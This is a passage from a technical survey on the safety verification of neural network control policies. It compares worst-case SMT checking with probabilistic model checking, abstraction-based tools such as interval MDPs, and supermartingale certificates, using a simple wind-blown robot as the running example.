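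Interval iteration solves the problem by running the recursion twice, once from a lower bound and once from an upper bound. The true value always lies between the two results, so the tool can safely stop when they are close enough. For the robot, the upper value stays at 1, and the lower value takes about 7,000 rounds to come within 0.001 of it. For some models, the tool must first simplify the graph, because otherwise the two values might never converge to each other. PRISM offers interval iteration as an option.

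Another sound method, optimistic value iteration, runs ordinary value iteration, estimates an upper bound from the result and then tries to prove that the estimate is a valid bound. When Volk and colleagues ran it in Storm on a children's board game with about 22,500 states, it took 0.018 seconds, compared with 0.015 for ordinary value iteration, and the two results differed by less than one in a million. At least for a model like this, the extra safety adds very little running time.

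Even a sound method can give a wrong result if the computer rounds a lower bound up or an upper bound down. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents an implementation of interval iteration and proves it correct, including the rounding, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The implementation is built into the model checker mcsta.

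These errors matter most in models where runs can revisit the same states for a long time, as in the robot model. The bridge model has a year counter that only goes up, so the computed values stop changing after about 20 rounds.

### What the model has to provide

COOL-MC needs a memoryless policy and a finite model. An engineer therefore has to round continuous quantities such as speed to a grid, unless they use a method that encodes the network inside the model checker.

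Above all, someone has to supply the probabilities, and an exact computation cannot correct wrong ones. Gross took the deterioration rates for bridges in middling condition from an earlier study of stay cables and made up the rest. The model also gives the policy each bridge's true condition, although inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points on the ten-point scale. The 3.55% therefore applies only to the model and is not a forecast for real bridges.

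If the chain is too large to build, statistical model checking can still estimate the probability from simulated runs. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) describes a version for neural policies, in which the network selects the action at each step of the simulation. The method needs an executable model but not a list of its states, and the number of runs required for a given margin of error does not depend on the number of states. However, for the robot's three-step collision probability of 0.001, an estimate within 0.0005 with 95% confidence requires about 7.4 million runs under Hoeffding's inequality, whereas the recursion gives the exact value in three rounds.

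## What does each verdict guarantee?

The robot cannot hit the wall within two steps, so the SMT query is UNSAT and the collision probability is 0. Within three steps it can, so the query is SAT and the probability is 0.001. The two treatments agree in this way for every finite model, since the query is SAT exactly when the probability is above 0.

### The support theorem

Removing the probabilities from a finite-state Markov chain, while keeping every transition that had nonzero probability, gives a worst-case model. A bad state is reachable in this model exactly when the chain reaches it with probability above zero.

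*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines the probability of a finite run as the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the worst-case model permits a run to a bad state, every factor is positive, so the run has positive probability. Conversely, if the probability of reaching a bad state is positive, at least one run to a bad state has positive probability, because the probability of reaching a bad state is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end at their first bad state. Every step of that run is in the support, so the worst-case model permits it. The proof also works without a horizon, because any run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps.

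A worst-case proof of safety does not depend on the Markov chain. UNSAT means that no wind sequence is harmful, so the probability of harm is 0 under every distribution, including those with correlated gusts.

A SAT result implies a positive risk only if each outcome has a positive probability regardless of what happened before. If gusts in a building never come three in a row, the witness of three consecutive gusts has probability 0 there, even if single gusts are common. The solver can exclude this witness only if an engineer adds the restriction to the query.

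### How much risk a witness implies

If every outcome has probability at least q at each step, whatever came before, then a witness with k steps has probability at least qᵏ, so the risk is at least qᵏ. In the gust example, this lower bound is 0.1³ = 0.001, which equals the exact risk.

At longer horizons, the bound is usually far below the true risk. With a horizon of ten steps, the solver might return a run of seven calm steps followed by three gusts. The formula then gives a lower bound of only 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Multiplying the actual probabilities along the run gives about 0.0005. The true risk is higher still, at 0.0078, because 107 runs lead to a collision within ten steps and the solver returned only one of them. A witness also gives no upper limit on the risk.

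A single run therefore usually cannot show that a system violates a probability bound such as "at most 0.01". Han and colleagues define a counterexample as a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. At a horizon of 13 steps, the robot's risk is 0.0107, slightly above 0.01. There are 637 bad runs, and the most likely has a probability of 0.001. The smallest counterexample consists of the 97 most likely bad runs.

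Han and colleagues find the most likely runs by solving a shortest-path problem. They set the length of each transition to the negative logarithm of its probability, so adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and the shortest path is the most likely run. The resulting sets of runs can be too large to read. For a protocol in which four processes elect a leader by drawing random numbers, the counterexamples grew to millions of runs. Han and colleagues compress such sets into patterns. For the robot, the pattern "any number of calm steps, then three gusts" describes 11 of the 97 runs. Without a horizon, it covers infinitely many runs with a total probability of 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

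If a model also contains nondeterministic choices, a counterexample must include an adversary. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) verify neural policies in such models for a whole set of starting states. Their counterexample consists of an adversary and one starting state from which the failure probability exceeds the bound. They search for it in a simplified model that merges many states into one. Two bad runs found there may both be possible but require different starting states, in which case their probabilities cannot be added. This problem does not arise when one bad run is enough for a counterexample.

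### Liveness and probability 1

The worst-case and probabilistic models can give different verdicts on liveness properties. One such property is that a robot starting in cell 2 eventually reaches cell 3 or the wall. It fails in the worst case, because gusts and calm steps can alternate and keep the robot moving between cells 2 and 1 forever. In the probabilistic model, each round trip has probability 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, so endless repetition has probability 0 and the property holds with probability 1.

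Researchers call such a property almost-sure. Runs that violate it may exist, but their total probability is 0. The exact gust probability p doesn't matter, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1, because a round trip has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

*Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) studies concurrent processes that make random choices while a scheduler decides which process moves next. The scheduler may follow any rule that is fair, meaning that it never neglects a process forever. For systems with finitely many states, the paper proves that the processes reach a goal with probability 1 under conditions that depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely each one is.

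*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) extended the result to all requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In Vardi's model, some states have random successors, and in others a scheduler that may remember the whole history chooses the successor. This is essentially an MDP in which an adversary chooses the actions. A program is correct if it meets the requirement with probability 1 under every scheduler. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) gave an algorithm for this check whose running time grows only quadratically with the size of the program but doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement, and proved that the double exponential is unavoidable in general.

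Whether a Markov chain with n states almost surely reaches a good state doesn't depend on the exact values of its positive transition probabilities. Let q be the smallest of these. Suppose that, wherever the chain goes before reaching a good state, it can still reach one. Then it does so within the next n steps with probability at least qⁿ, so the probability that it has not succeeded after m such periods is at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows. Otherwise, by the support theorem, the chain has a positive probability of entering a state from which no good state is reachable, so it reaches a good state with probability less than 1. PRISM and Storm rely on this when they search a model's graph for states whose probability of reaching a good state is 0 or 1.

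With infinitely many states, whether a system eventually stops with probability 1 can depend on the exact transition probabilities. *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in quantitative temporal logic* (McIver and Morgan, 2001) describes a counter that stops with probability 1/n² when its value is n and otherwise goes up by one. Starting from 2, it eventually stops with probability 1/2. If it stopped with the same positive probability at every step, however small, it would eventually stop with probability 1, although the possible transitions would be identical.

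An almost-sure property can also leave out the probabilities an engineer most wants to know. From cell 2, the robot reaches cell 3 first with probability 0.989 and the wall first with probability 0.011. These probabilities do depend on how often gusts occur.

### Fairness assumptions

A worst-case verifier can exclude the endless round trips without probabilities by assuming that the wind is fair. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) classifies the many versions of this assumption. Weak fairness requires a transition to occur infinitely often if it is always possible from some point on. Strong fairness requires the same of any transition that is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions.

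During the round trips, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 is possible at every second step but never happens. Weak fairness allows this because the move is not possible while the robot is in cell 1. Strong fairness excludes it, but only if the assumption applies to individual transitions. If an engineer assumes only that gusts and calm steps both keep occurring, the round trips remain possible, since they contain infinitely many of each.

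For finite models and properties that require the system to reach a good state, van Glabbeek and Höfner show that strong fairness of transitions gives the same verdicts as probability 1. For more complicated properties, the verdicts can differ. Suppose a coin repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails forever. Each outcome follows both heads and tails infinitely often, so the run is fair. But three heads in a row never occur, whereas with random tosses they occur with probability 1. *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (2024), which concerns large groups of simple interacting agents, found a mistake of this type in earlier work. A stricter definition of fairness restored the match with random behaviour.

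A proof that relies on fairness holds only if the environment is fair. If a draught always blows when the robot is in cell 2 and stops when it reaches cell 1, the wind is unfair and the round trips go on forever. Fairness also puts no limit on how long the robot takes to leave cells 1 and 2. Under the Markov chain, the mean is 1.2 steps, but a fair wind could keep the robot there for a million.

### Continuous noise

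The support theorem requires every possible step to have positive probability, which need not be true for continuous noise. If a sensor error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, each exact value has probability 0. A policy that fails only when the error is exactly 0.1 gives a SAT result, even though its risk is 0. Fairness between individual states has the same problem, so *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (2017) defines fairness for sets of states instead.

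A witness can still show a positive risk if slightly different errors lead to the same failure. This happens when the next state changes continuously with the error, the run ends well inside the failure region, and no decision in the run is a tie between two actions. Together, these errors have positive probability as long as every part of the noise range does. An engineer can look for such a witness by requiring in the query that the system fail by a margin. The bound qᵏ has no direct equivalent here, because the risk depends on the size of the range of harmful errors.

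UNSAT still means probability 0, provided that the modelled range contains every error that can occur. If the modeller cuts off a normal distribution at three standard deviations, each error falls outside the range with probability 0.0027. Over 100 steps, the probability that at least one error falls outside can be as high as 0.27, so UNSAT guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 0.27. A cut-off at five standard deviations lowers this limit to about 0.00006, but the wider range includes more extreme errors, so the solver is more likely to find a failure.

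### The guarantees side by side

| | Worst-case treatment | Probabilistic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about disturbances | Which outcomes are possible | Which outcomes are possible and how likely each is, usually with independence between steps |
| Starting states | One query can cover a whole region | A separate probability for each state, or an average over them |
| Horizon | Fixed, or unlimited if a method such as k-induction succeeds | Fixed or unlimited |
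| Costs | Highest possible cost | Expected cost and other averages |
| Counterexample | One run | A set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound |
| Model has wrong probabilities | No effect | Changes the computed risk |
| Model omits a possible outcome | Can invalidate a safety proof | Can make the computed risk too low |
| Model includes an impossible outcome | Can cause a false alarm | Can make the computed risk too high |

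Whether a policy passes can depend on how starting states are treated. Amir and colleagues let Aurora, a congestion controller, start in any state because it should recover from any situation. If risk is averaged over starting states instead, the average can be low even if one of them is dangerous. For example, if the robot starts in cell 1 on 1% of runs and otherwise in cell 2 or 3, its average risk in the first step is 0.001, but its risk when it starts in cell 1 is 0.1.

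Resource use shows a similar contrast. If every gust drains one unit of the robot's battery, the maximum drain over two steps is 2 units, while the expected drain is 0.2 units. An engineer would use the maximum drain to make sure the battery never runs out on a single trip, and the expected drain to estimate the electricity bill.

Small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the computed risk. If the true gust probability is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the three-step risk is 0.0017 instead of 0.001, so a 20% higher gust probability makes the risk 73% higher. The worst-case verdict stays the same. But if the model leaves out gusts that carry the robot two cells, both the worst-case and the probabilistic results for two steps are wrong.

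### Unlimited horizons

Without a horizon, the robot's query is SAT and its collision probability is 1. Neither result helps to judge the policy, because the version that steers towards the wall 5% of the time gets the same two results, although its average time to collision is about a third as long.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows that a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, a nonempty set of states that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. The theorem applies to continuous states and noise. It assumes that the system responds continuously, that the safe region is closed and bounded, and that the disturbances are independent and come from a known bounded range, every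 part of which has positive probability. The distribution within that range does not otherwise matter, so whether permanent safety is possible at all is a worst-case question.

A bottom component of a finite Markov chain is a group of states that can all reach one another and that has no exit. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a bottom component and then visits each of its states infinitely often, a standard fact that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use. A run with a positive chance of staying safe forever must therefore be able to enter a bottom component without bad states. Such a component is a robust invariant set. The robot has no robust invariant set, because it can reach the wall from any cell.

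If we add a shelter beyond cell 3, a calm step in that cell takes the robot inside, where it stays because gusts cannot reach it. The shelter is a robust invariant set. The robot can still meet three gusts before it gets there, so the worst-case result from cell 3 remains SAT at every horizon of three or more steps. But the probability of ever colliding falls from 1 to about 0.0012, or one in 820, so the probabilistic result is informative here even without a horizon.

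Wu, Ong and Xue use this structure when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. They compute a robust invariant set from the range of the disturbances, then use a finite sample of disturbances to find starting states from which the system probably reaches that set safely within a fixed number of steps. The system remains safe forever once it is inside the set, so a finite-horizon estimate is enough to give a guarantee with no time limit. The guarantee has a confidence level because the sample could be unrepresentative.

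Unbounded noise usually makes permanent safety impossible. If a system adds normally distributed noise to its state at every step, errors of any size are possible, and one eventually pushes the system out of any bounded safe region. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) therefore considers only finite horizons. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) gives an exception, in which the noise shrinks to zero as the system approaches a resting point. The resting point is then a robust invariant set, even though the noise elsewhere is unbounded.

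Where permanent safety is impossible, an engineer can choose a horizon that matches the length of the task or compute the mean time to failure. For the robot without a shelter, this mean is 1,020 steps, and the risk of failure within any long horizon of k steps is closely approximated by 1 − e^(−k/1,020). For 1,000 steps this gives 0.625, which matches the exact calculation to three decimal places.

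## How are probabilities kept when the states are too many to list?

COOL-MC visits every state that a policy can reach, which is impossible if the state includes a continuous quantity such as an angle or a speed. Verifiers can instead group states and let an adversary choose the state within a group, since the probability of each one is usually unknown. They keep probabilities only for events that are random in the original system, such as gusts. The adversary can always choose the state that the real system is in, so the maximum failure probability over all adversaries is at least the true risk.

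### The robot with grouped cells

The robot has few enough states to list, so we can compare a grouped model with the exact result. Suppose a verifier merges cells 1 and 2. Whenever the robot is in this group, the adversary decides which of the two cells it occupies, and a gust then occurs with probability 0.1. The most harmful choice is always cell 1, where a single gust causes a collision. A calm step moves the robot to cell 2, which is in the same group, so the adversary can put it back in cell 1. From cell 3, any two gusts therefore cause a collision, however many calm steps separate them. The grouped model gives a collision risk of 0.028 over three steps, which is the probability of at least two gusts, while the true risk is 0.001.

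| Groups (cell 0 is always separate) | Bound for 3 steps | Bound for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.271 | 0.651 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 0.028 | 0.264 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| No grouping (exact) | 0.001 | 0.0078 |

All these bounds are valid, but they are not equally useful. If the requirement is a risk of at most 0.1 within ten steps, the bound in the third row proves that the requirement is met and the bound in the second does not, although both use the same number of groups. Separating the cell next to the wall from the others helps most. Tools therefore refine their groups by splitting them where the bound seems too high, then recompute the bound.

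Keeping the probabilities also makes coarse groups less harmful. The real robot cannot collide within two steps, but the model with cells 1 and 2 merged allows a collision. A worst-case verifier using these groups would report a possible collision. The probabilistic bound is 0.01, which may still be low enough to accept the policy.

### Actions that fail at random

Bacci and Parker used this idea in MOSAIC, a tool that verifies deterministic neural policies whose actions sometimes fail. Each group of states is a box, and the tool works outwards from the boxes that contain the starting states.

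MOSAIC first divides a box into parts so that the network selects a single action in each part. To find the states where the network selects action a, the tool adds an output to the network that is negative exactly in those states, and computes bounds on this output over the whole box. If the upper bound is negative, the network selects a everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, it never selects a there. Otherwise, the tool halves the box along its longest side and repeats the test on each half.

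Each part becomes one choice for the adversary, and the probabilities come from the fault model. Suppose an action executes twice with probability 0.2. The part then leads with probability 0.8 to a box that contains all results of executing the action once, and with probability 0.2 to a box for executing it twice. These boxes usually contain some states that the system could not reach, which can raise the bound further. The result is an ordinary MDP, for which PRISM computes the maximum failure probability. A study of aircraft collision-avoidance networks uses a similar abstraction.

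Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC with this fault on two standard control tasks: balancing a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a velocity, and balancing a pole on a moving cart, whose state has four variables. The pendulum analysis used about 160,000 abstract states and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart analysis used up to 75,000 and took about 30 minutes. After 50 refinement steps, the pendulum model had about 225,000 states, and MOSAIC had found more starting regions with a failure probability of 0. But both analyses covered only seven time steps, whereas training episodes lasted up to 1,000.

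### Interval MDPs for randomised policies

Dividing a box in this way doesn't work for a policy that draws its actions at random, because the probabilities can differ slightly between any two states. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give a range for each probability. Their model is an interval MDP, which consists of:

- a finite set of states, some of which are starting states;
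- a set of choices j in each state s;
- for each s, j and next state s′, either the probability 0 or an interval [a, b] with 0 < a ≤ b ≤ 1.

At each step, the adversary first selects j, which here determines the part of the group that the system is in. It then selects an exact probability from each interval so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot's policy steers towards the wall with a probability between 0 and 0.05, depending on the robot's exact position within a cell. The probability of moving one cell inward then lies between 0.1 and 0.145, since a gust can also cause this move. The three-step risk is the probability of three inward moves in a row, which is at most 0.145³, or about 0.003.

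To compute such intervals for a neural network, Bacci and Parker have to deal with the formula that turns its outputs into probabilities. The network gives each action i an output zᵢ, and the policy selects action j with probability

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all actions. This formula is known as softmax. Mixed-integer linear programming cannot handle the exponentials, but it can find the highest and lowest value of each zᵢ over a group of states. That takes two optimisation problems per action, each with a variable for every ReLU that is 0 or 1. An upper bound on pⱼ then follows from the highest value of zⱼ and the lowest values of the other outputs, and a lower bound from the reverse.

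For example, suppose the output for "away" lies between 2 and 3 within a group, and the output for "towards" lies between −1 and 0. The probability of steering towards the wall is then at most e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 0.119 and at least e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e³) = 0.018. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme outputs may occur in different states. The published formula for the upper bound uses 1 minus the lowest output instead of the lowest output itself. This looks like a misprint, since the result would not always be an upper bound.

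### Robust value iteration and the upper bound

The highest failure probability within k steps follows from a recursion much like the one for Markov chains:

vₖ(s) = max Σ p(s′) · vₖ₋₁(s′).

The maximum runs over the choices j and over all distributions p that fit the intervals for j. The value is 1 in failure states, and v₀ is 0 in all other states. Bacci and Parker run this method, called robust value iteration, in an extended version of PRISM.

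There are usually infinitely many possible distributions, but the worst is easy to find. The tool first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns what remains to the most dangerous next state, up to that state's upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. In the robot example, the move from cell 2 to cell 1 has the interval [0.1, 0.145] and the move to cell 3 has [0.855, 0.9]. The lowest values add up to 0.955. The remaining 0.045 goes to cell 1, the more dangerous of the two, which gives probabilities of 0.145 for cell 1 and 0.855 for cell 3.

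Bacci and Parker prove that the result is an upper bound for every real state s in a group ŝ:

Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ vₖ(ŝ).

The proof is by induction on k. A group counts as failed if it contains any failure state, so the claim holds for k = 0. Suppose it holds for k − 1 steps. The real system selects an action with its true probability and moves to a state inside the group that the abstraction computed for that action. By assumption, the group's value is at least as high as the risk from that state. The true action probabilities lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so they are among the adversary's options, and the maximum over those options is at least the true risk. The published proof instead gives every transition the upper end of its interval. These values can add up to more than 1 and so not be a valid option, but the theorem still holds because the argument works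 with the true probabilities.

There is no matching lower bound. A group counts as failed if any of its states is a failure, so the result can exceed the true risk even if the adversary picks the least harmful probabilities.

### Results for three control tasks

Bacci and Parker split the groups of states until no action's probability varied by more than a set limit within any group. They compared rectangular groups with octagons and more general shapes. They also tried reusing an earlier group if it completely contained a new one, which saves time. The table shows some of the results from runs limited to three hours.

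| Task | Horizon | Shape | Limit on variation | Shortcut | Bound on risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
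| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

For cruise control, where the policy must not hit the car in front, the bound falls from 0.62 to 0.031 as the groups become more precise, so most of the 0.62 came from the abstraction. Most of the remaining 0.031 may too, since the method cannot show how much of it is real risk. More complicated shapes did not always help, as general polygons gave a bound of 0.47 in a setting where octagons gave 0.078.

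In the ball task, the policy has to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. The bound of 0 on its failure probability is weak evidence that the policy is good. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a failure probability of exactly 0 means that no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps. Any other policy would pass too, unless the 0 in the published table is rounded.

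Softmax makes all the action intervals in this method start above 0. Intervals from other sources, including those estimated from data, may start at 0, which leaves it unclear whether the transition can occur. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how this happens when an over-approximation enlarges the set of reachable states and adds transitions that never appear in the sampled data. This uncertainty matters most without a horizon, because whether a system reaches a good state with probability 1 can depend on which transitions are possible.

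### Building the model with SMT queries

Vinzent and colleagues combine an SMT solver with probabilities. Their systems have whole-number variables, and each action can involve both random outcomes and nondeterministic choices. The method groups states that satisfy exactly the same predicates, which are linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. It starts with a single predicate, the failure condition, and adds others as needed.

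To find the transitions between groups, the method sends queries about single decisions to Marabou. For the robot with cells 1 and 2 merged, one query would ask whether the group contains a cell where:

- the network selects "away";
- a calm step leads to cell 3;
- a gust leads back into the group.

The answer is SAT, with cell 2 as the solution, so the model gets a choice that leads to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and back to the group with probability 0.1. A second query returns cell 1, where a calm step stays in the group and a gust hits the wall. A third query, for a cell where a calm step leads to cell 3 and a gust hits the wall, is UNSAT because no single cell allows both. Each query has to cover all outcomes of an action at once, since separate queries for each outcome could not exclude such combinations.

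The finished model is an MDP in which the adversary resolves the system's nondeterministic choices and also picks a state within each group. An algorithm then computes the maximum probability of failure over an unlimited number of steps. If this maximum is within the required bound, the policy is safe.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their method, which keeps the probabilities, with an earlier worst-case version that turns every random outcome into a separate nondeterministic transition. The two methods took similar amounts of time to build the model as the number of predicates grew, presumably because each action has only a few random outcomes.

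### Why probabilistic counterexamples are hard to check

If the computed maximum is above the bound, either the policy is unsafe or the groups are too coarse. In a worst-case analysis, the verifier uses the solver to check whether the real system can produce one bad run through the groups. With a probability bound, it has to check a set of bad runs. Each run must be possible in the environment and follow the network's decisions, and all of them must share a starting state so that their probabilities can be added.

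Testing for a common starting state requires one query about all the runs together, including the network's decisions along each run. In 8 of the 32 test instances, the sets grew to more than 10,000 runs, and six of these instances did not finish. To save time, Vinzent and colleagues test only one promising subset of the runs, so they can miss a real counterexample. They then split the groups further and try again. Because the system has finitely many states, this process eventually gives a correct verdict, but it may take impractically long.

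### Bounds from both sides

A confirmed set of bad runs also gives a lower bound on the risk, which the method of Bacci and Parker cannot provide. Vinzent and colleagues combine this with an upper bound to narrow the range in which the risk must lie. They tested policies for stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and transporting packages, with random accidents such as a block dropping onto the table. The next table shows three policies for stacking four blocks, where a policy fails if too many blocks are on the table.

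| Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |

The result proves that the largest network fails a requirement of zero risk but meets a requirement of at most 0.2. A worst-case verifier would classify all three policies as unsafe and could not show that the largest network has about half the risk of the smallest.

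The analysis finished for 16 of the 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In ten of these 16, the policy failed with a probability of at least 0.95, so only six results concern policies with a lower probability of failure. Of the 16 unfinished instances, five still gave a probability range narrower than 0.3. Ten others, all from the puzzle and transport tasks, gave only a range from 0.1 to 1.

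Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. These tools do not accept a neural network as input, so they had to encode the network in the model, with rounded numbers for the tools that do not support real-valued variables. Only one run finished across all the configurations they tried. In that run, Storm solved an instance with six blocks and a 16-neuron network in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 seconds for the new method.

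COOL-MC needs no such encoding, so this comparison doesn't show how it would have done. But Vinzent and colleagues say that listing every state is not feasible in any of their benchmarks.

### Barrier certificates for the worst case

So far, each action has had a finite number of random outcomes. Continuous noise has infinitely many, so a finite model must group noise values as well as states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes using a certificate instead of a finite model. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state and whose existence proves the property. The main difficulty is finding one.

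Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, introduced barrier certificates for the worst case. For a system that moves in steps, a barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B does not increase in any step, whatever the disturbance.

B starts at 0 or below and can never increase during a run, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state. Prajna's own version is for systems that change continuously, where the third condition is that the rate of change of B is never positive. For systems described by polynomials, one can use convex optimisation to search for a polynomial B. Prajna mentions a successful application to a NASA life support system with ten continuous variables.

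If the disturbances are random, the third condition is very strict, because B must not increase under even the rarest of them. Prajna notes that such systems are usually judged unsafe in a worst-case analysis, and proposes a condition on the average instead. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2007) presents both versions.

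### Supermartingale certificates and their probability bound

A supermartingale is a random quantity that does not increase on average from one step to the next, although it may do so in individual steps. To prove that a system stays safe with probability at least ρ, a verifier needs a function V with these properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
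- From every state that is not unsafe, the average of V after one step is at most V(x).

Suppose we follow the system for k steps but stop early if it reaches an unsafe state. V is at most 1 at the start and does not increase on average, so its average at the end is also at most 1. Let p be the probability that the run has reached an unsafe state. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states and at least 0 elsewhere, so its average at the end is at least p/(1 − ρ). Therefore p/(1 − ρ) ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ 1 − ρ. This is true for every k, so the bound also holds with no limit on the number of steps.

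For the original robot, no certificate can give a useful bound, because it eventually collides with probability 1. But with the shelter beyond cell 3, which the robot enters on a calm step and never leaves, the following values work:

| Position | V | Average of V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 10 = 1 |
| Cell 2 | 10 | 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 91 = 10 |
| Cell 1 | 91 | 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 820 = 91 |
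| Wall | 820 | – |

V is 1 where the robot starts and 820 at the wall, so the risk of hitting the wall is at most 1 in 820. This is also the exact risk. Other certificates can give weaker bounds. If we lower the value at the wall to 500, all the conditions still hold, but the bound is only 1 in 500.

No worst-case barrier certificate exists for this robot. B would have to be 0 or less in cell 3 and positive at the wall, but three gusts take the robot from cell 3 to the wall, and B could not increase in any of them. The supermartingale V can rise from 1 to 10 in a gust because calm steps, which are nine times as likely, lower it to 0.

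### A neural certificate for 99.9999%

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network, V, as the certificate. They use it to prove that a system reaches its goal, and avoids all unsafe states on the way, with probability at least ρ. The proof requires V to decrease on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). Because V starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, one of these happens after at most 1/ε steps on average, so the system cannot run forever without either happening.

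Training does not guarantee that the network meets the conditions, so a verifier has to check them. It divides the state space into small boxes, tests the centre of each and adds a safety margin for how much the values could change within the box. To bound the average of V over the noise, it also divides the noise range into cells and weights the highest value of V in each cell by the cell's probability. This again treats the cell as random and the position within it as a worst-case choice.

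This check is harder when ρ is high. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe states. Such a steep function needs large safety margins or tiny boxes. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their numerical examples, with ρ = 0.9999, this allows boxes more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. They also compute tighter limits on how quickly the networks' outputs can change.

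| Task | State variables | Highest probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

Without the two improvements, the same program proved only 80% for the pendulum, in 12 minutes, and did not reach 90% within the 30-minute limit. The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. In a preliminary test with four variables, the method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

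These proofs cover an unlimited number of steps, whereas Bacci and Parker's pendulum result covers six. However, the pendulum models differ, and Badings and colleagues have the advantage that their program can change the policy as well as the certificate when the check fails. The guarantee therefore applies to the adjusted policy, not necessarily to the one that reinforcement learning produced. The method also requires that the distribution of the noise be known and have a bounded range.

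Reinforcement learning may offer a way to find certificates. Many training algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, with later rewards counting for less. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a suitable reward, this function can be converted into a certificate for a property that holds with probability 1.

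One example is the property that the robot without a shelter, starting in cell 2, eventually reaches cell 3 or the wall. The run ends there, and from then on the robot collects a reward of 1 per step. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the highest possible value is 10. The value is about 8.82 in cell 2 and 8.05 in cell 1. Subtracting the values from 10 gives a certificate of 1.18 in cell 2, 1.95 in cell 1, and 0 in cell 3 and at the wall. The average certificate after one step is 0.1 · 1.95 ≈ 0.20 from cell 2 and 0.9 · 1.18 ≈ 1.06 from cell 1, so the certificate decreases on average from both cells.

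The theorem also covers continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on a small grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly and confirm the probabilities with PRISM. In a larger system, a neural network would only approximate the value function, and a verifier would still have to check that the approximation meets the theorem's conditions.

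## What happened when aircraft collision-avoidance networks were verified both ways?

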